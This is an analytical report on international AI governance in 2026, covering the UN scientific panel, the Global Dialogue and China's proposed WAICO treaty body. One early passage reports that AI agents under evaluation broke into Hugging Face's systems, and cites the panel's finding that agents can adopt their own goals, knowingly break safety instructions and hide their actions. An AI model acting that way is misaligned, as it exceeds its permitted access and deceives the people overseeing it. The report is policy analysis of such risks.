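The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and met in person for the first time in Madrid in April. On 1 July it released a preliminary report, which had taken about three months to write.

The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to security, human rights and child safety. Its central problem, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Bengio said in the panel's press release that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned that the pressures now behind AI's development would not produce the gains AI promises.

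In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the report's definition of AI with earlier ones by the OECD and the European Union and found that the panel gave less prominence to the people who design AI systems. He reasonably worries that governments may copy the wording into their own policies, since the report is a reference text. But he also quotes a passage in the report that blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", so the panel did not overlook human responsibility.

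The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had now come together in a real system.

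The panel found that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It said AI developers could adapt incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

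As the advisory body had hoped, the panel examined a major incident within months and published its findings while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. To publish this quickly, the panel used a thematic brief, which gets less scientific review than the annual report, and released it in an unedited version. The findings are also directly relevant to one of the advisory body's conditions for considering an agency, the prospect of uncontrollable AI. The panel can provide evidence on that condition, but its mandate prevents it from recommending an agency.

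### What came out of Geneva

The Dialogue is open to all governments and to companies, researchers and civil society. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules.

Governments launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Its first co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. The ITU reported that they began six months of consultations in January 2026. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

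Accounts of the attendance differ widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 from nearly 170 states. Just after the meeting, the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The sources may have counted different things, such as registrations and people in the room. Even by the lowest figure, the meeting was far broader than any held by GPAI or the G7.

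According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities. The discussions had four similar themes: AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights.

The meeting's main product was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance's *Co-Chairs’ Summary*, an 18-page text that López and Tammsaar released on 8 September. It calls for sustained investment to narrow the gaps in computing power, data and skills, and for the protection of human rights and of children in particular. Governments did not negotiate the text and have not committed to anything in it. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reported that the UN also launched an AI Resource Hub at the meeting, and noted that the UN's own work on AI remained scattered across many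 bodies.

The broad themes hid disagreements between governments. Legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! compared the statements governments made in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries. The scholars found one theme on which the UN might get actual commitments, which was giving every country access to AI and the ability to govern its use.

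Governments also disagreed about what should come next. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". This includes the choice between the present light arrangement and something closer to an agency.

### The American objection

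When the General Assembly voted on the panel in February 2026, the American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. In New Delhi the same month, Michael Kratsios also rejected global AI governance.

The objection is a weak description of what the two bodies can do. The panel cannot prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary. The United States had also let the resolution containing these terms pass six months earlier.

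The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process could lead, because a government that doesn't want an agency has some reason to resist the early steps. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Guterres called in Geneva for a global governance mechanism for AI. The resolution also asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to find "common understandings" among governments, which goes further than writing a summary.

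Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, defended the process in Geneva, saying that AI was too consequential for a few to shape. Guterres has stressed that the panel offers independent science to every government. That is a good argument for the panel, since most countries can't assess frontier models themselves, but a weaker one for giving the UN authority over AI, which would require cooperation from the countries that host the main developers.

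Developing countries have a more practical interest in gaining access to computing power and skills, and Oweke's account shows that they also wanted a greater say in the panel than they got. The American view that governance should be local offers little to a country whose people use foreign AI models and whose government has no influence over the companies that build them. Such a country may also get little from the Dialogue unless richer governments follow it with money. The Global Network Initiative reported that participants in discussions after the Geneva session raised the lack of finance for the global South.

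### A new institution or a borrowed secretariat?

| Test | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty in force | No. It rests on a General Assembly resolution. | No. It rests on the same resolution. |
| Legal personality | None evident. The UN has it. | None evident. The UN has it. |
| Its own staff | No. UN employees support the 40 experts. | No. UN employees organise it, and two ambassadors chair it. |
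| Compulsory dues | No. It relies on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions. | No. The same applies. |
| A seat under a host-country agreement | Through the UN | Through the UN. Sessions alternate between Geneva and New York. |
| A continuing task between meetings | Yes | In part. The co-chairs consult governments before each session. |

The UN itself passes all six tests, but it is using its existing secretariat to support two new processes rather than building a new standing institution. The General Assembly asked Guterres to support both "within existing resources and mandates", so UN employees have to do this work alongside their other duties.

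Governments were also careful about which employees would do the work. The UN already has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which could have served as the AI office that the advisory body wanted. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states did not want to put it in charge and preferred to use a working group of many UN agencies. Oweke explains that these agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking supply of donations. Sharing the work gives the panel and the Dialogue a wider range of expertise, but leaves no single office responsible for the result.

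The arrangement resembles GPAI's position inside the OECD, but the OECD's core budget includes money for AI work, whereas the General Assembly gave the panel and the Dialogue no new money. The UN bodies do have a mandate from almost every government. One unhappy member could also do them less damage than Britain could do to the International AI Safety Report by withdrawing. The United States still owes the largest share of the UN's regular budget despite losing the February vote, although it can pay late.

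The next test is the second Dialogue, which the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The main difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including everyone gives a forum legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The Dialogue's results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms, well over a year before the first panel members' three-year terms end.

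## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. Unlike GPAI or the UN's scientific panel, it is meant to have its own treaty, secretariat and annual dues. By early November 2026, 38 countries had signed its founding agreement. Three must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and by early December only China and Russia appeared to have approved it, so WAICO has no visible staff or budget.

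### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

Chinese president Xi Jinping put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which set out principles but created no organisation. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to two of those principles: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a global public good within the UN framework.

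Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described it as part of China's effort to make AI development and governance more open and equitable. Some coverage described it as already launched, including *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, although governments had nothing to sign for another year. The Outlook Business article mentioned training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models, which are still the core of the plan.

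Xi promoted the idea of the organization at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. On 17 June 2026 Chinese officials told a press conference that they were speeding up preparations, as Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. No country had formally announced by then that it would join, according to The Next Web.

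The first public commitments came at the signing ceremony on 16 July. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the president's staff, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended as a guest. Xi announced the organisation's creation at the World AI Conference the following day.

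Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July. Five countries signed the next day at a group meeting with a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats in Beijing represented Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that the ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania also signed that day.

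### Who has signed and who has ratified

The table lists the 37 signatories that SESEC names, with Russia under Asia as in its list.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
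| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of countries at 38, according to the state news agency report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The report does not name the additional country.

None of the 37 named countries belongs to the OECD, although Brazil, Senegal and Serbia take part in GPAI. In Southeast Asia, seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines are not on the list. India is not on it either.

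SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That looks high. By a rough count, they have about 40% of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those live in China.

Joining WAICO does not rule out cooperation with the United States. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks after signing up to an AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington, as Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reported.

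None of the 38 countries is legally a member until the agreement takes effect, though the Chinese government calls them all "founding members" and SESEC titles its list "Member States".

China was the first to approve the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, ratified it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026), less than four months after the signing.

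Russia followed by a simpler route, a government decree accepting the agreement, which Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). The government published the decree on 18 November and told the foreign ministry to notify China, the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik reported in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026). In treaty law, acceptance normally has the same effect as ratification, so the decree should count as ratification once China has received the notice.

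### What the agreement provides

Outsiders had little information about WAICO for several weeks after the ceremony. In early August, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote that little was known about how it worked or was funded. Her comments appear in the institute's collection of expert views, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

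The text of the agreement is public, and SESEC lists a copy on the Digital Watch website among its sources. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has published an analysis that cites the main provisions by article number. The analysis covers much of how WAICO is meant to work, but not how much money it will have.

**Purposes and functions.** Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

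- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way, so that it is available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
- to narrow the gap between countries by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
- to address the risks of AI together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to match members that need technology or skills with members that can supply them, and to help countries build their own capacity. It is to coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage joint research and open-source development, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations.

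These tasks are broad, and the agreement sets no targets for them. A body that aligns, coordinates and shares best practices can influence national rules, but it does not inspect anyone or license AI models. None of these functions includes an obligation like the International Energy Agency's requirement that members hold oil stocks.

Article 5 creates a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which takes the decisions and meets in plenary once a year. It elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council can also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and it can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, SESEC reports. Governments that do not want to join could therefore still follow the work as observers.

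Article 7 requires at least two-thirds of all members to be present for a valid decision. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Magliveras writes that if all 29 original signatories were members, any 13 could carry a decision. The correct number is 14, because the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. He also warns that in an organisation of three members, with a quorum of two, a single vote could be enough. That is true only if the other member present abstains and the Council's rules don't count abstentions.

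| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

His underlying worry still holds after the correction. If WAICO starts with China, Russia and one other country, China and Russia could outvote the third while the Council settles its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of dues, which later members would inherit. A Council of 38 could revise those choices, but only by consensus or a two-thirds vote.

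Under Article 7, all members have equal votes and China has no veto. This is unusual for a powerful founding state. The United States, for example, received a large share of the votes in Intelsat and the International Energy Agency. China may have decided that equal votes would make the organisation more attractive to developing countries. It also has influence as the host, the leading AI power among the signatories and probably the largest funder.

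Article 9 requires members to pay annual contributions, which the Council will set. The scale is to follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also take account of each member's level of development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries.

In such a system, each class corresponds to a number of units, and the organisation divides its budget by the total number of units to set the contribution per unit. If the Council placed one country in a class of 20 units and another in a class of one, the first would pay twenty times as much. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal union as their model. One practical advantage is that almost every country already has a class there, so the Council would not have to negotiate a new scale.

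Starting the organization could still be expensive for its earliest members. Andrew Wyckoff's rule of thumb was that a new international body needs at least USD 5 million a year. Split equally, that is about USD 132,000 each for 38 members, but almost USD 1.7 million each for three. China will probably have to cover most of the early costs in some form.

WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it may earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not restrict or distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard depends on who sits on the Council, so it would be weakest in the first months, when two or three governments might decide whether to accept a donation from a Chinese technology company.

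Article 10 opens membership to all states and, unlike GPAI's rules, sets no policy conditions, but the Council must approve each application. Under Article 17, a member can withdraw by giving at least one year's written notice and must pay any outstanding dues. This makes leaving slower and potentially more expensive than it was under GPAI's old rules.

Magliveras does not discuss legal personality or immunities. International lawyers normally infer legal personality when an independent organisation needs it to do its work, and WAICO will need it to employ a secretariat and collect dues. Immunities are harder to infer, and usually come from explicit terms in the founding treaty or a separate agreement with the host country.

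The agreement puts WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai. The day after the signing, the RCC, a regional communications body for former Soviet states, still described the headquarters as "planned" in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the signing names Shanghai, and in November the ministry's spokesman called China the host country, but neither mentioned a host-country agreement with WAICO.

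Under Article 15, the organisation's founding agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, two fewer than the Council of Europe's AI convention. This lets China start the organisation quickly, without waiting for 38 separate approval procedures. Magliveras sees a risk that if few countries follow the first three, the organisation would have only a handful of members despite its global name, and some of them might leave.

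### What exists in December 2026

The agreement does not appear to be in force yet. It needs three ratifications and has two, from China and Russia. Any other signatory could supply the third, and that could happen within weeks because some governments can approve such a treaty by decree, as Russia did.

Chinese officials treat WAICO as unfinished. Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, said on 9 November that China would keep working to turn the organisation into a functioning body, 曹 and 孙 reported. He spoke of the "preparation process" and said the focus would be practical cooperation and training for developing countries. After the late-July signatures, WAICO was still settling its leadership, according to SESEC. China does not appear to have announced a head, staff numbers, a budget or a building since then.

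Some of the July headlines were therefore premature. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) appeared when no government had ratified the treaty. The claim to be first is defensible if it means an independent organisation with its own treaty, since GPAI is intergovernmental but operates inside the OECD. The claim will be fully accurate only when the treaty takes effect.

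The planned programme is clearer than the administration. Shortly after the ceremony, reporters for the same state agency listed three areas of work, 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*:

1. Capacity building has priority, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
2. WAICO will match countries' needs with other countries' strengths, support the use of AI across members' industries and encourage open-source projects.
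3. It will support the UN's role, including the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

The three do not include testing AI models for safety, although Article 2 makes safe AI one of the organisation's purposes. WAICO's programme therefore overlaps much more with the training centres the UN's advisory body recommended than with the institute network's work.

Alongside these plans, Xi announced in July that China would provide AI training and seminars for developing countries, set up cooperation centres with other regions and deploy an AI-powered weather warning system, as CEIAS reported. These are commitments by the Chinese government that do not depend on the agreement's entry into force, and other signatories have no duty to pay for them.

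This helps the countries that want the training, because China can begin before WAICO has any staff. But a course that the Chinese government designs, pays for and teaches is bilateral aid, even if all the participants come from WAICO countries. It would become the organisation's own work if the Council chose the subjects and the Secretariat ran it from a common budget. When WAICO starts to report results, it will be worth checking whether the courses it counts are its own or China's.

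### The case that supporters make

Xi called WAICO's creation a milestone in the history of AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading international institution in the field. According to Xinhua, Guterres called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and argued that every nation needs a seat at the table.

Politicians say such things at ceremonies, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the organisation will achieve. But Guterres's presence gave China valuable recognition. He also argued that a handful of countries and companies could not govern AI, but this argument favours wide participation in general and supports the UN's own dialogue at least as much as it supports the organisation.

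Participating governments have welcomed the organization in general terms. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that membership reflected its commitment to AI and digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Pakistan backed efforts to narrow the global AI divide, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). Neither article mentions a specific project or amount of money that the country expects.

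An anonymous Asian diplomat gave Reuters a more practical explanation, according to The Next Web. The diplomat said China has been gaining ground in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills, and presents itself as the champion of countries that the AI race is leaving behind. Seven ASEAN countries signed, which is consistent with that explanation.

*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper 经济日报, argues that AI governance lags badly behind the technology, is fragmented, and gives developing countries far too little representation. The point about representation is well founded, as the count by the UN's advisory body showed. Fragmentation is a weaker argument for WAICO, because a new organisation adds one more body. It would reduce fragmentation only if it took over work from existing bodies or coordinated closely with them.

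### Is it a vehicle for Chinese standards?

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, considers WAICO part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions. In comments to CEIAS, he argues that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", the view that each state may control its own internet and technology without outside interference. In practice, he says, that means deferring to state control of information.

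Caster thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing existing forums. An organisation that trains officials, coordinates research and sets technical standards gradually changes what people consider normal practice. Its members can then promote the same practices in more influential bodies. He is especially concerned about Serbia, a European state that gave the organisation early legitimacy.

Caster's mechanism is plausible, and the agreement could allow for it, because Article 3 includes aligning governance rules and technical standards. There is no evidence yet that this is happening, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

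Human rights are a fair test of his argument. The four purposes Magliveras lists for WAICO include ethical and trustworthy AI but do not mention human rights, which are central to the Council of Europe's convention. China's defenders could answer that WAICO upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights. But the Charter is much less specific than the convention's duty to let people challenge a decision that relied on AI.

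Chinese officials also stress how little membership requires. According to 孙 and 周, joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others and will not place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. Kazakhstan's double signature supports the claim about cooperation. The assurance about constraints appeals to governments that dislike regulation, but it also gives critics a reason to doubt that WAICO will do much about AI's risks.

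Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a framework for activities that China already carries out with individual countries, and thinks critics are mistaken to treat it as a body for setting norms. In her view, it could give China more partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and new channels for Chinese AI products. Standards would then spread more through the infrastructure and models that countries adopt than through documents.

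Her account of the first few years is more convincing because it matches both the planned programme and China's existing pledges. She also explains why the organization appeals to members without assuming that they share China's politics. American policy on foreign access to frontier models changed quickly in 2026, so China could look like the steadier supplier.

She adds a possible benefit that Caster leaves out. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and these models are spreading because they are cheap and permissively licensed. If WAICO promoted rigorous testing, the countries that use these models would be safer. So far, China has not made such testing a priority for the organisation.

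The economist Alicia García Herrero, in the same CEIAS collection, looks at the commercial side. Chinese developers release many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and China hopes to make such models the global default. WAICO's support for open-source development would suit that strategy. But García Herrero points out that a company can't charge much for something users can copy, and fierce competition has already cut Chinese developers' margins.

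Open weights also reduce some of the risk of depending on China, because a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel. It could not do that with a service that a foreign company controls. The ministry would still depend on outsiders for newer models, chips and probably expertise.

SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. It also notes that most signatories have limited technical capabilities. This matters more than the voting rules, because few of the eighteen governments that can formally outvote China could draft a rival technical standard.

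### What international lawyers see

Magliveras is less worried about Chinese values than about whether the organisation will hold together and what its decisions could lead to. He suggests that WAICO might produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from UN discussions. He also cites A. Basu, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, who expects China to use WAICO's work to influence debates at the UN.

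WAICO is quite likely to influence the UN process. Its 38 governments can agree on a position before bringing it to the Global Dialogue, and under Article 3 WAICO is to promote convergence with the UN process. WAICO is much less likely to make binding rules. Its functions under Article 3 are to coordinate and build consensus, and China has told members not to expect unnecessary constraints. If the Council claimed the power to make binding rules, a two-thirds majority could impose them on countries that had joined for the training.

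Magliveras also imagines the UN's scientific panel drafting a legal instrument in which WAICO's work would be central. The panel's current mandate does not allow this, so the Dialogue is the more realistic route.

He thinks that AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it. He sees WAICO as a newcomer trying to take over a role the UN has left unfilled. That may overstate the organisation's ambition. WAICO has no mandate to regulate the companies that build advanced AI, and most of those companies outside China are in countries that have not signed.

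He also mentions a Russian expert council's suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa have all signed. But India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates also belong to BRICS and are not among the named signatories, so WAICO does not simply represent the group.

### The agreement and the organisation on the six tests

| Test | What the agreement provides | What operated in early December 2026 |
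|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty in force | Entry into force after three ratifications | Apparently not in force. China and Russia have approved it. |
| Legal personality | Probable, because WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation | None before entry into force |
| Its own staff | A Secretariat | No head or staff announced |
| Compulsory dues | Annual contributions on a graded scale | None owed yet, and no budget announced |
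| A seat under a host-country agreement | Headquarters in Shanghai | No host-country agreement announced |
| A continuing task between meetings | Yes, through the Secretariat and any working groups | Only preparations, which China leads |

WAICO currently passes none of the six tests. If the agreement works as written, it will pass at least five, and all six once it has a host-country agreement. GPAI and the Hiroshima process, by contrast, already have work under way but have almost no legal form of their own.

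A third ratification would change the first two rows, but it would not by itself create an office. The new members would still have to convene the Council, elect a chairperson, adopt financial rules and agree what each of them pays. Someone would then have to hire staff. The OECD could skip much of this in 1961 because it inherited a working organisation, but WAICO has none to inherit.

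## Did the missing institution cause the new ones?

One explanation for the newer AI bodies is that the Western-led efforts left no permanent organisation behind, so other governments built one. A rival explanation is that most countries had no part, or little say, in those efforts. Only the first explanation implies that a treaty and a headquarters for GPAI would have changed what happened next. Under the second, countries outside GPAI would still have been excluded.

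The evidence suggests that countries' exclusion from earlier initiatives did more to prompt the new institutions than the lack of a standing institution did. But exclusion doesn't explain which countries signed the WAICO agreement, and China had its own reasons for proposing it.

### What each claim predicts

In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) describe how dissatisfied governments use one international institution to challenge another. In what they call regime shifting, a coalition moves an issue to an existing body with a more favorable mandate or voting rules. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich countries wanted stricter patent rules. Developing countries resisted in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote, so the rich countries took the issue to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization.

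Competitive regime creation means founding a new body. Germany thought the International Energy Agency (IEA) was too focused on fossil fuels and large-scale supply. Germany led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), with support from Denmark and Spain, and 75 states joined as signatories in January 2009. The United States and the IEA's secretariat had strongly resisted the plan.

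The UN's scientific panel and dialogue resemble a mild form of regime shifting, because they gave AI a place in an organisation where every country has a vote. It was mild because Western governments helped negotiate the terms and none formally opposed them. WAICO looks more like competitive regime creation, but it fits Morse and Keohane's definition only in part. They set three conditions:

1. An institution already exists, with a mission and established practices.
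2. A dissatisfied coalition turns to a different institution.
3. The rules or practices of the two conflict, or the challenger significantly changes the existing ones.

GPAI can meet the first condition without a treaty, because the definition covers informal institutions. The third condition is doubtful, because WAICO has adopted no rules that conflict with GPAI's and governments can take part in both.

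The first condition fits poorly with the missing-institution claim, because it describes governments building rivals to institutions that already exist. The IEA had a treaty, a budget and a secretariat in Paris, and Germany still wanted another agency. This doesn't refute the claim, because the definition excludes cases where governments built something where no institution existed, and Morse and Keohane describe rivalries between institutions rather than offer a theory of their causes. But IRENA does show that having a permanent organisation doesn't prevent governments from creating a rival.

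The two claims lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | If the missing institution was the cause | If exclusion was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' reasons | Complaints that nobody kept the work going between meetings | Complaints about who makes the rules and who gets the technology |
| Signatories | Some countries that had tried the Western-led efforts and found them too weak | Mostly countries outside those efforts |
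| Timing | Proposals follow signs that the Western-led efforts would stay informal | Proposals follow exclusion from groups or technology |
| Effect of a permanent GPAI | It would probably have prevented a rival | Little, unless it also admitted many more countries |

### What the founders said

Chinese leaders have mostly talked about access and fairness. The Shanghai conference where Li Qiang proposed the organisation also adopted an action plan on AI governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025). The plan, in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls for faster construction of data centres, computing power and clean energy, and promises to help the global South "truly contact and apply artificial intelligence".

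A year later the reasons were much the same. In June 2026 CGTN presented the planned organisation as a response to developing countries' calls to bridge the digital divide. The Oman Observer reported that Xi Jinping called it a move "to answer the call of the Global South" in his July speech. According to DW, he also warned of "new historical injustices" in AI.

Chinese criticism of the Western-led efforts is about membership. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which calls the Hiroshima process an example of exclusive rule-making by a small group. The institute also cites China's position at the UN that a few developed countries must not dictate global AI rules. This complaint would apply equally if the G7 process had a treaty and a permanent staff.

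*China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* likewise reports that China criticised the AI summits for sidelining developing countries' priorities. Staff at the Indian magazine India's World prepared this explainer with AI assistance.

Among Chinese sources, the newspaper 经济日报 comes closest to the missing-institution claim when it complains that AI governance is fragmented. That complaint could be read as a call for a central organisation or as an objection to having too many bodies, which is a different problem from having none that lasts.

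Other supporters' reasons are also closer to exclusion. Ethiopia and Pakistan spoke of digital development and the global AI divide. TICON Africa, which campaigns for WAICO, argued that African countries should help shape AI governance instead of relying only on standards from other continents, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*.

Such statements are limited evidence of motive, because a government that wanted influence over other countries' technology would also talk about fairness. But if the lack of a permanent body had been an important grievance, the founders would have had good reason to mention it, since it was a respectable argument for creating one.

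The claim that the missing institution led to new ones has stronger support at the UN. The UN's advisory body counted the countries left out, and it also complained of poor coordination between initiatives and weak follow-through on commitments. A permanent staff could have helped with both. But governments then gave the UN's new panel and dialogue no staff of their own, so they can't have considered the lack of staff the most urgent problem.

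### Who signed

The table counts how many of the 37 named WAICO signatories had joined GPAI or endorsed either of two summit declarations. The first row uses the membership list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and the Bletchley row uses the UK government's list. The New Delhi row gives a minimum, based on the endorsers named in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

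| Initiative or text | WAICO signatories that joined | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia | 3 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Russia | at least 4 |
| None of the three | | at most 29 |

This appears to support the exclusion claim, since 34 of the 37 are outside GPAI and 31 are outside both GPAI and the Bletchley group. Some of those 31 had a looser connection. For example, Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam belong to Japan's Friends Group, although their companies could not file Hiroshima reports.

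But no OECD member signed the WAICO agreement, and OECD members make up most of GPAI, so the better comparison is among countries outside the OECD. Of the 155 UN member states outside the OECD, eight belong to GPAI. Three of those eight signed (38%), compared with 34 of the other 147 (23%). The pattern was similar for Bletchley, where four of the twelve non-OECD countries later signed the agreement, although one of the four was China itself.

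With only eight countries in the GPAI group, one signature more or less would change the result a lot. Even so, there is no sign that belonging to GPAI discouraged governments from joining WAICO, or that being left out led them to join. Even if all 38 WAICO signatories had come from the 118 countries that the UN's advisory body found were in none of the seven earlier initiatives, 80 of those countries would not have signed.

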